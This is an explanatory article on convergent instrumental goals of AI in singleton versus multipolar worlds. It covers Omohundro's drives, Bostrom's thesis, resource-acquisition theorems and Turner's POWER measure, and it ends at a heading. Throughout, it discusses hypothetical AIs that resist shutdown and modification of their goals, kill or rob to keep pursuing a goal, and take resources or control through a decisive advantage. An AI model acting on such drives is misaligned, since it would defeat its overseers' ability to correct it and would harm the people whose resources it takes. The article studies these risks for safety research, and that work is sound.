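# Instrumental goals of AI systems in a singleton world and in a multipolar world

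## What are convergent instrumental goals, and what separates a singleton from a multipolar world?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share certain instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve a final one. Money is a familiar human example, since people with very different goals can mostly use more of it. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied the idea to artificial intelligence in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012. Both concluded that a capable enough AI would probably seek survival, resources and better abilities, whatever else it wanted. Later writers often describe this as seeking power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals.

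Most of these arguments are about one dominant AI that no rival can oppose, which is the best-known form of what Bostrom calls a singleton. The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several agents have comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. An AI in such a world must consider how the others will respond to its actions, so the same predictions may not hold.

### The chess robot and the two lists

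The standard example is a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives it a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent values them) that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. This goal doesn't mention survival, but an unplugged robot wins no games, so if the robot foresees that a roboticist will unplug it, it has a reason to prevent this. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, since its utility function doesn't penalize murder. It also has a reason to rob banks to pay for chess books and tutors, and to break into computers to get more computing power for its algorithms. It would resist anyone who tried to make it care about checkers as well, since it would then play less chess.

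Omohundro later reduced the argument for each drive to a single conditional sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). If a robot's goal is to play good chess, and something else would help it do so, then the robot should pursue that thing. He adds that the same logic applies to committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. The argument is hard to fault in this form, but its second premise, that the thing would help, depends on circumstances. For example, more computers help with chess as long as taking them does not provoke someone into destroying the robot.

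The paper that began this literature is Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He called these goals "drives", by which he meant tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, counts six of them, and they can be listed as follows:

- Self-improvement: the system models its own workings and makes itself better at its task.
- Rationality: it clarifies its goals, writes them down as a utility function and behaves more and more like the rational agent of economics.
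- Preserving the utility function: it guards that function against modification.
- Guarding the measurement of utility: it keeps its own scorekeeping honest, so that the chess robot does not simply raise its counter of games won.
- Self-protection: it tries to avoid damage and shutdown.
- Resources: it acquires space, time, matter and free energy, and uses them efficiently.

The grouping has varied. Omohundro's 2013 version has four clusters, and the *Basic AI drives* entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site devoted largely to reasoning and AI, lists another set of four that includes creativity.

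Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an inner tug of the kind that people feel and sometimes resist. Nobody has a drive to file a tax return, he points out, although filing one is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies. He named five goals of his own:

- Self-preservation: an agent that is still around later can still act for its goal later.
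- Goal-content integrity: an agent that keeps its present final goals is more likely to go on serving them (he allows exceptions, some of which arise from dealings with other agents).
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and better information lead to better decisions.
- Technological perfection: better technology gets more of what the agent values out of the same inputs.
- Resource acquisition: matter and energy can serve almost any goal once the technology is good enough.

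Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that attaining any of several instrumental values would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The thesis does not cover every agent or every goal. Bostrom stresses that it also does not predict particular actions, since a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds humans in its reasoning) might find ways to pursue resources that no human would think of. He pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If orthogonality is true, an observer can infer almost nothing about an AI's final goals from its intelligence, and convergent instrumental goals are one of the few things the observer can still predict.

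Something can help to realise a goal without agents pursuing it, so one part of the thesis can be true without the other. *Institutional AI*, a 2026 governance paper, treats it as established that convergent goals appear in advanced systems whatever their final objectives. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to inferring what agents will do from what would help to realise their goals. As a point of logic, the objection is right. Learning Mandarin would help with many human ambitions, but most people who do not speak it never start, because it takes years and other means serve them better. Bostrom connects the two parts by arguing that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons and act on them. But an agent can recognise a reason and still find that the drawbacks outweigh it, and many of those drawbacks come from other agents. That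 may be part of why *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

Early arguments for convergent instrumental goals already mentioned other agents, though only in passing. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explains the drive to rationality with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller wastes fuel driving in circles, and anyone who notices can profit from it. Omohundro describes competitors as a force that pushes an agent towards rational behaviour. He thinks a self-improving AI would go further and remove weaknesses that no one is yet exploiting, if doing so takes few enough resources. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet a bookmaker who could exploit its incoherent beliefs loses little by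 keeping some of them, and saves the effort of fixing them. On his account, the strength of at least one instrumental goal therefore depends on which other agents the agent expects to meet.

An early disagreement about whether AIs would cooperate was also largely about how power is distributed. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that any AI with enough foresight would see that disregarding others works only briefly, until, as he later put it, "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". He also claimed that cooperation and trade are convergent instrumental goals, according to *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016). Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman asked in reply what would happen if the AI were so powerful that others could not threaten it. Neither argument refutes the other, because Fox and Shulman drop Waser's assumption that others can retaliate.

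### Singletons, decisive leads and multipolar worlds

Bostrom defines a singleton more broadly than the term's usual use suggests. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be a singleton, but a world government on Earth would not be one if independent space colonies were within reach.

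A singleton does not need a ruler. Bostrom imagines a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted the code, and can monitor and enforce compliance, the holdouts have a selfish reason to join. If the code then spreads everywhere and is prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across all of society, it is a singleton. All these cases, he says, share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. By 2012 he was writing more narrowly of a "superintelligent singleton", an AI that faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition and can set global policy on its own. Most arguments about instrumental goals concern this kind of singleton.

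A singleton could form if one agent gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take complete control. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, notes that the advantage depends on the agent's situation, so a technology that would have let an agent conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. It also notes that domination can be much harder than destruction. A state with a nuclear arsenal can do enormous damage without being able to make the other nuclear states obey it. An agent could also have a decisive advantage and choose not to use it, and a singleton could form by agreement without any agent ever having had one.

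How large a lead is large enough? The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, measure it in time. In their simplest model one AI starts ahead of another. The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the follower prepares a defence as soon as it can. A single AI ends up in control if

attack time < lag time + defence time,

where the lag is the leader's head start. If an attack takes thirty days to prepare and a defence takes twenty, a head start of eleven days is enough and one of nine is not. The model assumes that the two AIs cannot avoid the conflict by bargaining, which is a good deal to assume, but it does show that quite a modest lead can be decisive when defence is slow.

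The term "multipolar" comes from international relations. According to an EA Forum (2021) entry on polarity, scholars in that field call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar when it has one, two, or more than two centres of power. People who write about AI tend to use "multipolar" more loosely for any world with more than one centre of power, so a world with two evenly matched AIs counts as multipolar.

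The number of AIs, the number of independent goals they have, and how evenly they share power are separate things. If the chess robot makes a thousand copies of itself, they share one goal and have little reason to fight if the goal is for any robot to win good games of chess, but they are competitors, despite running identical software, if each wants to win itself. Omohundro notes that the value of copying depends on exactly how the goal is formulated. He adds that even copies with the same goal would usually want to preserve themselves, because each is surer of its own commitment than of the others'. Bostrom suggests that for some purposes it makes more sense to count software agents by their final values than by their bodies or memories. In an extreme case from the LessWrong Wiki, the weaker of two AIs with the same goal might destroy itself to make way for the stronger.

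Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a multipolar outcome is preferable to a singleton. Suppose each new AI has a one in ten chance of being aligned, that is, of sharing humanity's values. With a single superintelligence, humanity has a one in ten chance of a friendly ruler. With a large population, about a tenth of the AIs will be on humanity's side, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think is the better bet. But this estimate relies on the law of large numbers, which requires the AIs' values to vary independently. A million copies of one trained system might all be aligned or all be misaligned, in which case the large population is no safer than the single AI.

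Bostrom's singleton can also contain an enormous number of agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, so variety of goals does not make a world multipolar. The distinction depends on whether anyone, or any set of shared rules, can reliably overrule the rest.

### Three environments

Since "singleton" and "multipolar" leave a lot of room between and within them, a finer scale is useful. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, supply one. They drew it up to ask when an AI would change its own final goals, but it serves for other instrumental goals as well. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, might find itself in any of three environments:

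1. It is by far the most powerful agent around and does not have to worry about how others treat it.
2. It faces a few agents powerful enough that it has to be at least somewhat concerned with how they treat it.
3. It competes with comparable AGIs so intensely that doing slightly worse than its peers would probably mean not surviving.

The first environment is the singleton as most writing about AI describes it. The second does not require agents to be equally powerful. Humans who can still switch an AI off are powerful enough to count, even if the AI is better than they are at nearly everything. The third differs from the second more in the margin for error than in the number of rivals. Two AIs in a race to the death would belong in the third, while a large population with well-enforced property rights might belong in the second.

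An AI can also move along the scale. Miller and colleagues open with a story about a paperclip-making AGI that begins under programmers who can turn it off, grows until it can impose its will on humanity, and then expands into space. There it meets a few alien superintelligences that form coalitions against one another, and eventually thousands of peers, whose competition pushes them all to the edge of survival. A prediction about this AGI could be right at one stage and wrong at the next.

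### A little game theory

When other agents affect the outcome, an agent's best action depends on what they do. Game theory is the standard way to work this out. A game lists the players, each player's strategies, and the payoff each player receives for every combination of strategies. For example, two chess robots, A and B, each have their own computer. Each can leave the other's computer alone or try to seize it, and they choose once, at the same time. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

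| | B leaves A alone | B tries to seize |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves B alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A tries to seize | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If B attacks, A gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both attack and each gets 1. Each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

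The dilemma is not a constant-sum game, because its payoffs do not always add up to the same total. In the table the totals are 6, 5 and 2, and both robots would be better off with a truce if they could trust each other to keep it. Chess is constant-sum, since a win scores one point, a loss none and a draw half a point each. One player's gain is the other's loss, so no agreement between them can leave both better off.

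A small change in the payoffs can change the result. Suppose each robot booby-traps its computer so that a one-sided seizure brings the attacker 2 instead of 5. If B holds back, A now does better to hold back too, since 3 is more than 2, so mutual restraint becomes a second Nash equilibrium. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a robot that expects an attack prefers 1 to 0. The robots' final goals are the same as before, but whether each has a reason to grab resources now depends on what it expects the other to do.

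Rivals can remove an instrumental goal or create one. In 2012, Bostrom noted that an agent that starts late may have little reason to expand if its competitors have already secured the resources within reach. A footnote in the same paper adds that unwanted arms races give agents reasons to develop technology that do not apply to a singleton. He conceded that for a superintelligence that cannot rule out powerful peers, strategic considerations complicate the convergent reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend", and that they may be important qualifications to his own examples. He did not say whether those qualifications would weaken or strengthen the drive for power.

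## What would a single dominant AI be expected to want?

An AI without rivals would still have a reason for each of the five goals on Bostrom's list, though not always the same reason as before. Imagine the chess robot alone in the world, with an endless supply of good chess programs to play against. It has no roboticist to fear and nobody to beat to the next computer, but its parts still wear out, and it could still use more of them. (Whether an agent would act on such reasons is a separate question, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* insists.)

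### The five goals without rivals

A single dominant AI would still have reason to preserve itself, but it would face fewer kinds of danger. Omohundro expects a rational system to store its data redundantly, spread it over several places, secure itself against intrusion and learn to detect deception. A lone AI would still want redundant, dispersed data in case of fires or supernovas, but security and detecting deception would be useful only if somebody might break in or lie. It would also have no special reason to protect any one machine. Bostrom points out that software can switch bodies and make exact copies of itself, so the AI has reason to ensure only that some agent with its goals continues to exist.

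The case for goal-content integrity is stronger for a singleton. Bostrom describes four reasons an agent might deliberately change its final goals, and two of them require other agents. It might adopt a goal so that partners will trust it, or because others care what its goals are. The other two still apply to a singleton. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate, or it might delete a part of its utility function that takes more resources to store than it is ever likely to be worth.

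Bostrom makes his strongest claim about cognitive enhancement for an AI that is not yet a singleton. Suppose its final goals are fairly unbounded, so more resources would always help, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. It could then gain a decisive advantage and shape the future of Earth-originating life and of all the cosmic resources within reach. Bostrom argues that a rational agent in this special case would place a very high instrumental value on improving its own mind. For example, if coming first is worth a million times as much to the agent as coming second, then raising its chance of coming first by one percentage point is worth about ten thousand times as much as second place.

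Much of the urgency to become more intelligent comes from the possibility that a rival will become dominant first, and a singleton no longer faces that risk. Greater intelligence would still improve its decisions, but thinking takes time, storage and energy, and an agent may prefer to do less of it. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. A singleton with an easily secured goal might likewise give up some of its intelligence.

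A singleton has two other reasons to want more intelligence. First, an agent with access to reliable experts needs less knowledge of its own, but a lone superintelligence has nobody better to ask. Second, it has fewer reasons to stay ignorant. In standard decision theory, the value of a piece of information is how much it raises the expected value of the agent's best decision. This is never negative, since the agent can always ignore what it has learned. Bostrom notes that the result assumes, among other things, that other agents cannot see into the agent's mind. If others can tell what an agent knows, learning a secret can expose it to people who would force the secret out of it, but a singleton need not worry about this.

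### Technology, and reasons to leave it alone

A superintelligent singleton would have reason to perfect the technologies that help it shape the world as it prefers. Bostrom thinks these probably include space colonisation and molecular nanotechnology, or some still better method of manufacturing. Whether a technology counts as an improvement depends on the goals of whoever is judging it. He thinks the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good instrumental reasons to do so, since the looms threatened to make their skills obsolete. A singleton that is one AI with one goal would judge a technology by that goal alone, while a world republic would still include people who, like the weavers, could lose from it.

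Bostrom also gives five reasons why a singleton might not develop a technology:

- It expects to have no use for it.
- The cost is too high for the expected benefit, perhaps because the singleton cares much less about the future than about the present.
- One of its final values forbids that line of research.
- It is not certain to remain stable, and the technology could help to break it up or make a breakup worse. A world government might avoid tools that would make rebellion easier, or easy ways to produce weapons of mass destruction.
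- It made a binding commitment not to develop the technology, and the commitment still holds although breaking it would now be convenient.

The last two do involve other agents, either inside the singleton or in its past. A world government has more reason to worry about rebellion than a single AI, unless the AI has made copies of itself whose goals might diverge. Since a singleton is not in an arms race, it could have less use for new weapons than a state does today, but just as much use for better mines, power stations and computers.

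### Would it stop at modest resources?

Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to conclude that an AI with no social world would be content with enough computers to run its mind and perhaps a pleasant virtual reality. People gather far more than they need to live on, and he attributes much of this to social motives such as status, mates and influence. Such an AI has none of these motives, but Bostrom gives two reasons why the conclusion still doesn't follow.

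The first is that mature technology would give the AI uses for far more than that. More computers would let it run faster and for longer, or create more lives and civilisations, physical or simulated. It could also use more matter to build backup systems and perimeter defences. Such projects could easily use more than one planet's resources.

The second reason is that acquiring more resources would come to take very little effort. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the materials it finds. Once an AI can make one, it needs only a single successful launch for the copies to spread through as much of the universe as they can reach. Even an AI that cares only about its home planet could then use the resources of distant galaxies to calculate how best to arrange the planet and to build ever stronger defences around it. The returns would fall steeply, but so would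 the effort required, and Bostrom thinks the process might go on indefinitely.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a way to send probes to every galaxy within reach. Machines take Mercury apart over about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, which then powers the launches. With fusion rockets for braking, about 1.5 billion probes would be aimed at some 760 million galaxies. The launches would take six hours of the Sun's output if each probe delivers a self-copying machine weighing 30 grams. That weight is a guess based on nature, where an acorn of about a gram can grow into an oak. With a 500-ton machine, which is closer to a detailed design from 1980, the same launches would take 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as the weakest. If large dust particles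 were ten times as common, getting beyond our local group of galaxies would become problematic.

Even 11,400 years is short next to the age of a galaxy, so the claim of low cost holds up fairly well for a patient AI. It does less well for an impatient one. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts the future, and replies that discounting shrinks the present cost of a later launch as much as it shrinks the present value of the gains. Suppose a probe costs C at launch and brings in resources worth B when it arrives d years later, and the agent multiplies values by δ for each year of delay. A launch t years from now is worthwhile if

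δ^(t+d) × B > δ^t × C, or more simply δ^d × B > C.

Whether a journey is worthwhile does not depend on its launch date t, as Bostrom says, but it does depend on its length d. At a discount of one percent a year, a thousand-year journey must return about 23,000 times the resources spent on it. A journey to another galaxy takes millions of years, and at that rate no galaxy holds enough resources to justify the trip.

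Bostrom's other example is an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making and counting them, it checks them repeatedly, because it might have miscounted or one might be defective. Each check adds less than the last, but the agent keeps checking, and keeps acquiring resources to check with, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

This example depends on the condition about other actions. Suppose the agent scores success as 1 and failure as 0, starts with a one percent doubt, and cuts that doubt to a tenth with each check. The first check is worth 0.009, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. The agent never stops if checking doesn't lower its score, but it stops after two checks if each one lowers the score by 0.0001.

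An agent that wants only 32 paperclips has nothing else to spend its time on, so it is not obvious what would make it stop checking that it has them. The checking might damage the paperclips, or other agents might object to a planet full of inspection equipment and dismantle it. A singleton has no rivals to do this, so it lacks one of the few reasons to stop.

Designers could also choose a goal that gives the AI a reason to stop acquiring resources. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's later book, mentions risk-averse preferences, short time horizons and easily fulfilled goals as ways to make large investments less attractive. An AI that cares only about the number of paperclips on its desk at noon tomorrow would gain nothing from reaching the Andromeda galaxy. Bostrom's reply therefore covers a great many goals, but only those that extend far enough into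 the future and for which more resources are always at least slightly useful.

A dominant AI that wants more resources might wait to use them. Computation takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling, so Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic suggest that a civilisation that wants as much computation as possible would save its energy for a much later era. Waiting could increase the amount of computation it can do by a factor of up to 10³⁰. It might still want to claim the resources early, since cosmic expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, but it could look inactive for a very long time.

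Some of a singleton's reasons to expand involve possible rivals. Omohundro expects agents to acquire resources quickly, partly to keep others from using them. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation with no use for the universe might still fill it with police probes, either to stop its own dissidents from escaping or to keep an unknown alien civilisation from taking it first. A singleton could have the same concern about aliens, because it may not know whether rivals exist beyond what it can observe.

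### Two agents that might not expand

Bostrom contrasts the singleton with agents that may have little reason to accumulate resources, such as one that lacks the technology to acquire them easily or to turn raw matter into anything useful. Expanding may use up more resources than it brings in, even if the agent has no rivals. For example, a chess robot that cannot turn sand into a computer gains nothing from owning a mountain of it.

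The other is the late starter, which may want resources as much as the singleton does and have equally good technology, but finds everything within reach already claimed. Armstrong and Sandberg find that starting early is a large advantage, since older civilisations can reach a far greater share of the universe than younger ones. But Omohundro notes that when others hold the resources, an agent has a motive to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Bostrom's example shows that rivals can remove the reason to colonise empty space, but that they remove the reason to acquire resources only if the owners can defend what they have and will not sell.

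### A model of taking what is useful

The informal arguments do not establish exactly when an AI would take resources from a place it does not care about, such as a planet with people on it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to answer this question. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions, or keeps some in reserve, and chooses an action in each region. Resources include machines and techniques as well as energy and matter. The resources the agent has put into a region determine which actions it can take there. The action and the region's current state determine the region's next state and the resources the agent gets back. The agent can always do nothing in a region, which requires no resources.

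The agent scores each region by its final state, adds up the scores and picks the plan with the highest total. If every state of a region gets the same score, the agent is indifferent to that region, and anything it does there is purely instrumental.

The argument uses what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a series of actions in one region that gives back all the resources put into it and at some point yields new ones. Solar panels are an example, since they cost energy to make and later repay it. The paper proves three theorems, which in plain terms are as follows:

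1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there fits alongside a best plan for the other regions, then some best plan takes resources from the region. Taking them does no harm to anything the agent values.
2. If those resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, then every best plan takes resources from the region.
3. The same holds for an agent that does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference that the region's state could make to its score.

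The following small example uses the rules of the paper's Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. A bit can be 1, 0 or X, where X means used up. The agent can burn a 1 or a 0, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. There are two regions, a workshop that starts as 0000 and a garden that starts as 1010. The agent starts with no energy and gets one point for each 1 in the workshop.

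Suppose the AI is indifferent to the garden. If it leaves the garden alone, it has to burn two workshop bits to change the other two, and ends with 2 points. If it burns all four garden bits, it can change all four workshop bits and get 4 points. Since 4 is more than 2, the second theorem applies. The only best result leaves the garden as XXXX.

Now let each 1 in the garden be worth w points. The best results are these:

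| Value of a 1 in the garden | Workshop at the end | Garden at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Less than ½ | four 1s | XXXX |
| Between ½ and 1 | three 1s, one X | 1X1X |
| More than 1 | one 1, three Xs | 1111 |

The third theorem guarantees that the agent takes from the garden when 4 > 2 + 4w, or when w is below ½. When w is between ½ and 1, the agent still burns the garden's 0s because it doesn't value them. When w is above 1, it takes nothing from the garden and puts the workshop's energy into the garden instead. But if people live in the garden and prefer it as 1010, they lose in every row.

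Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds these results unsurprising. He grants that an agent that cares nothing for humanity will not treat it well, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning without a thought for their welfare. But he objects that the designers choose the weights and could give the human region a large one, so that resources would tend to flow towards humans. The last row of the table partly supports this objection. A large weight protects the garden from being stripped, but the agent fills it with what the agent values, so the designers also have to get the pattern right. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is hard because human preferences are complicated. Thorstad correctly replies that their theorems do not show that it is hard.

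He also suggests limiting how much utility the agent can get, or making it risk-averse. A limit alone would not be enough, since the agent with 32 paperclips already has one. A limit combined with some concern for people could work much better, because the last tiny gain in certainty would no longer be worth harming anyone.

Plenty of resources elsewhere would not by itself protect Earth, because an AI can mine both the asteroids and Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore argue that anyone who expects it to leave Earth alone has to show that stripping Earth would use more resources than it yields. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a web page that accompanies a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares this with people who destroy chimpanzee habitat although they already have plenty of land. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky estimates that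 an AI capturing the Sun's whole output would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of it by leaving Earth its sunlight, which is like asking a man with $170 billion for $77. He thinks the AI would still refuse without a reason to agree. Because the loss is so small, though, quite a weak reason would be enough.

### Other agents and trade in the model

The model contains only one agent that makes choices. Other agents can exist inside a region, but only as part of the rule for how that region responds to the agent's actions. Trade is therefore another way to get resources from a region, and the agent uses it when it yields more than force would.

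Suppose the people in the garden offer to produce three units of energy for the agent if it leaves the garden alone. The agent would end up with 3 points by accepting and 4 by using force, so it refuses. If the people could resist so well that force brought in only one unit, the agent would get only 2 points by force and would do better to accept. (If nothing stops it from accepting the energy and burning the garden afterwards, it will do both.) Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this example to answer Waser's claim that cooperation is a convergent instrumental goal. They accept the claim as long as trade is the easiest way to get what humans have, an assumption they consider reasonable if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage would have better options than trade.

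The model also leaves out much of what rivals could do. What happens in one region depends only on that region's state and the agent's action there, so a rival in one region cannot retaliate in another. No one can steal or destroy the resources the agent holds in reserve. The proofs rely on resources never being a disadvantage, which is true in this model. If others could see a stockpile and attack it, an agent might be better off with a smaller one.

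## What happens to measured power when a second agent enters?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has only one agent that makes plans. Measuring each agent's power helps show what changes when there is a second. The usual measure is POWER, which researchers write in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word.

### POWER for one agent

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) defines power for an agent that moves through a fixed set of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which leads to a new state, and a reward function gives that state a score. A reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as one received now, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

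The POWER of a state s is calculated in four steps:

1. Draw a reward function R at random.
2. Find V*(s), the highest discounted total reward that an agent with this reward function can get from s onwards.
3. Subtract R(s), the reward for s itself. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* explains, power should reflect only the ability to shape future states.
4. Average the result over many draws and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, which puts it back on the scale of a single reward.

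In symbols, where E is the average over reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

A simple example is a robot on a three-by-three grid that can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. Each cell has a random reward between 0 and 1. If the robot cares about almost nothing beyond its next step, its POWER is the average of the best reward it can reach in one step. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so its POWER is 0.75 in a corner, where it can reach three cells, 0.80 on an edge, where it can reach four, and 0.83 in the centre, where it can reach five. The centre also scores highest for more patient robots, because no cell is more than two steps from it. The differences shrink as patience grows, since a very patient robot can walk to the best cell from anywhere and stay there.

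In the maze studied in Harris and Suo's post *Instrumental convergence* (2022), a short-sighted agent has the most POWER at the junctions, while a far-sighted agent's POWER is concentrated in a few cells near the middle. This might give several far-sighted agents reason to compete for the same cells.

POWER describes a position, but showing that agents will seek high-POWER positions takes a further argument. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), summarizes the main theorem as saying that if the agent can observe everything, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and stays alive. Suppose a patient robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a hall with three rooms and settle in one of them. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes. In 18 of them, the highest reward is in one of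 the rooms, so the robot does better to stay on.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that are far from optimal. One example is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6, picks option A if the number is 1, and otherwise picks B. The rule picks B for five of the six numbers without comparing the options. The theorem requires that changing the number can switch the choice from A to B, so it does not apply to a rule that always picks A.

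"Most" here means most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. Philosophers such as Thorstad doubt that we can learn much from this about the goals real AI systems will have.

### Why the definition breaks down

The definition assumes that there is one best value the agent can get from a state. With a second agent, there may be several. The game between the two chess robots with booby-trapped computers had two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint (worth 3 to each) and mutual attack (worth 1 to each). There is also a third, in which each robot attacks half the time and has an expected payoff of 1.5. The most that robot A can expect is therefore 3, 1 or 1.5, depending on which equilibrium the robots play.

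Turner first thought that power among several agents might be the ability to get one's way against everyone else's best efforts. Robot A can guarantee itself only 1, so its power would be 1 even if robot B were peaceful. Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, chose to hold the other players' strategies fixed instead. A player's POWER is then the best expected reward it could get by changing only its own action, averaged over the goals it might have:

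POWER(i, σ) = E[max over a of f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here σ is the set of all players' strategies, σ₋ᵢ is that set without player i's strategy, t is player i's goal, and f is the reward player i can expect from action a. In the example, robot A's POWER is 3 if B holds back and 1 if B attacks.

Holding the other agent's strategy fixed removes the ambiguity, but the measure then misses the advantage a player can gain by giving up an option. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel has fewer options but wins, because the other driver now has to swerve. With the other driver's strategy held fixed, giving up an option can never raise a player's POWER. Turner mentions the example in the comments on the post and says it is outside the scope of the work.

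### When one player's gain is another's loss

Stavrianos and Turner prove a theorem about constant-sum games. Each player has a goal drawn from a distribution that everyone knows, and they all act once, at the same time. For every combination of goals and actions, the rewards must add up to the same total c. Then:

- The players' POWER adds up to at least c.
- It adds up to exactly c if, and only if, they are playing a Nash equilibrium.

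Suppose robot A hides a spare part in one of two sheds, and robot B has time to search only one of them. Whoever ends up with the part gets 1 and the other gets 0, so c is 1. (Each robot has only one possible goal here, so there is nothing to average over.) The totals depend on how well they play:

| A hides the part in | B searches | A's POWER | B's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always the left shed | always the right shed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
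| the left shed 80% of the time | either shed at random | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| either shed at random | either shed at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row A is already keeping the part, but B could take it by searching the other shed, so both have a POWER of 1. In the second row B can win 80% of the time by always searching on the left. When A plays better by no longer favouring the left shed, its own POWER stays at 0.5, but B's falls from 0.8 to 0.5 because B can no longer gain from A's mistakes.

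A player's POWER is the most it could get against the others' current strategies, so POWER is never less than the player's expected payoff. The players' expected payoffs add up to c, so their POWER adds up to at least c. The two sums are equal only if no player could do better by changing its own strategy, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

One commenter on the post found the result nearly obvious, since a better opponent leaves less room to win, but Turner had expected the total to be c however well the players played. Another commenter objected that the measure gives everyone more power when everyone plays badly, which does not match what people mean by the word, and suggested using each player's share of the total instead. That is a fair point about the word "power", although the extra POWER in the table does correspond to a real opportunity.

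Stavrianos and Turner conclude that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. This would fit an older conjecture that agents do not fight over resources until they are sufficiently advanced. But the theorem requires complete opposition, meaning that A's and B's rewards for each outcome add up to a constant, c. B's goal therefore determines A's, so the theorem does not cover two agents whose goals are unrelated.

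Turner has added a warning to the copy of Stavrianos and Turner's post on his website. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat reward functions as specifying an AI's goals, because rewards in training are closer to a setting for how strongly each example changes the system. The theorem still holds for players whose goals are specified by reward functions, but a list of possible training rewards is not a list of the final goals an AI might end up with.

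### When the players share a payoff

POWER need not be scarce when its total can change. The two robots with booby-trapped computers have a combined POWER of 6 if neither attacks and 2 if both do. If A attacks first, B's POWER drops from 3 to 1, and when B attacks in return, A's also drops to 1.

Games in which all players receive the same payoff are the opposite extreme from constant-sum games. Stavrianos and Turner suspect that each player then has as much POWER as it would have if everyone else did exactly what it wanted. This is true if the players coordinate on the best outcome, but they might not. Suppose two robots with the same goal are carrying a table. Each gets 2 if they both go through the left door, 1 if they both go through the right door, and nothing if they head for different doors. If both are in the habit of going right, neither gains by switching alone, so each has a POWER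 of 1 when it could have been 2.

### An AI that adapts to a human who does not

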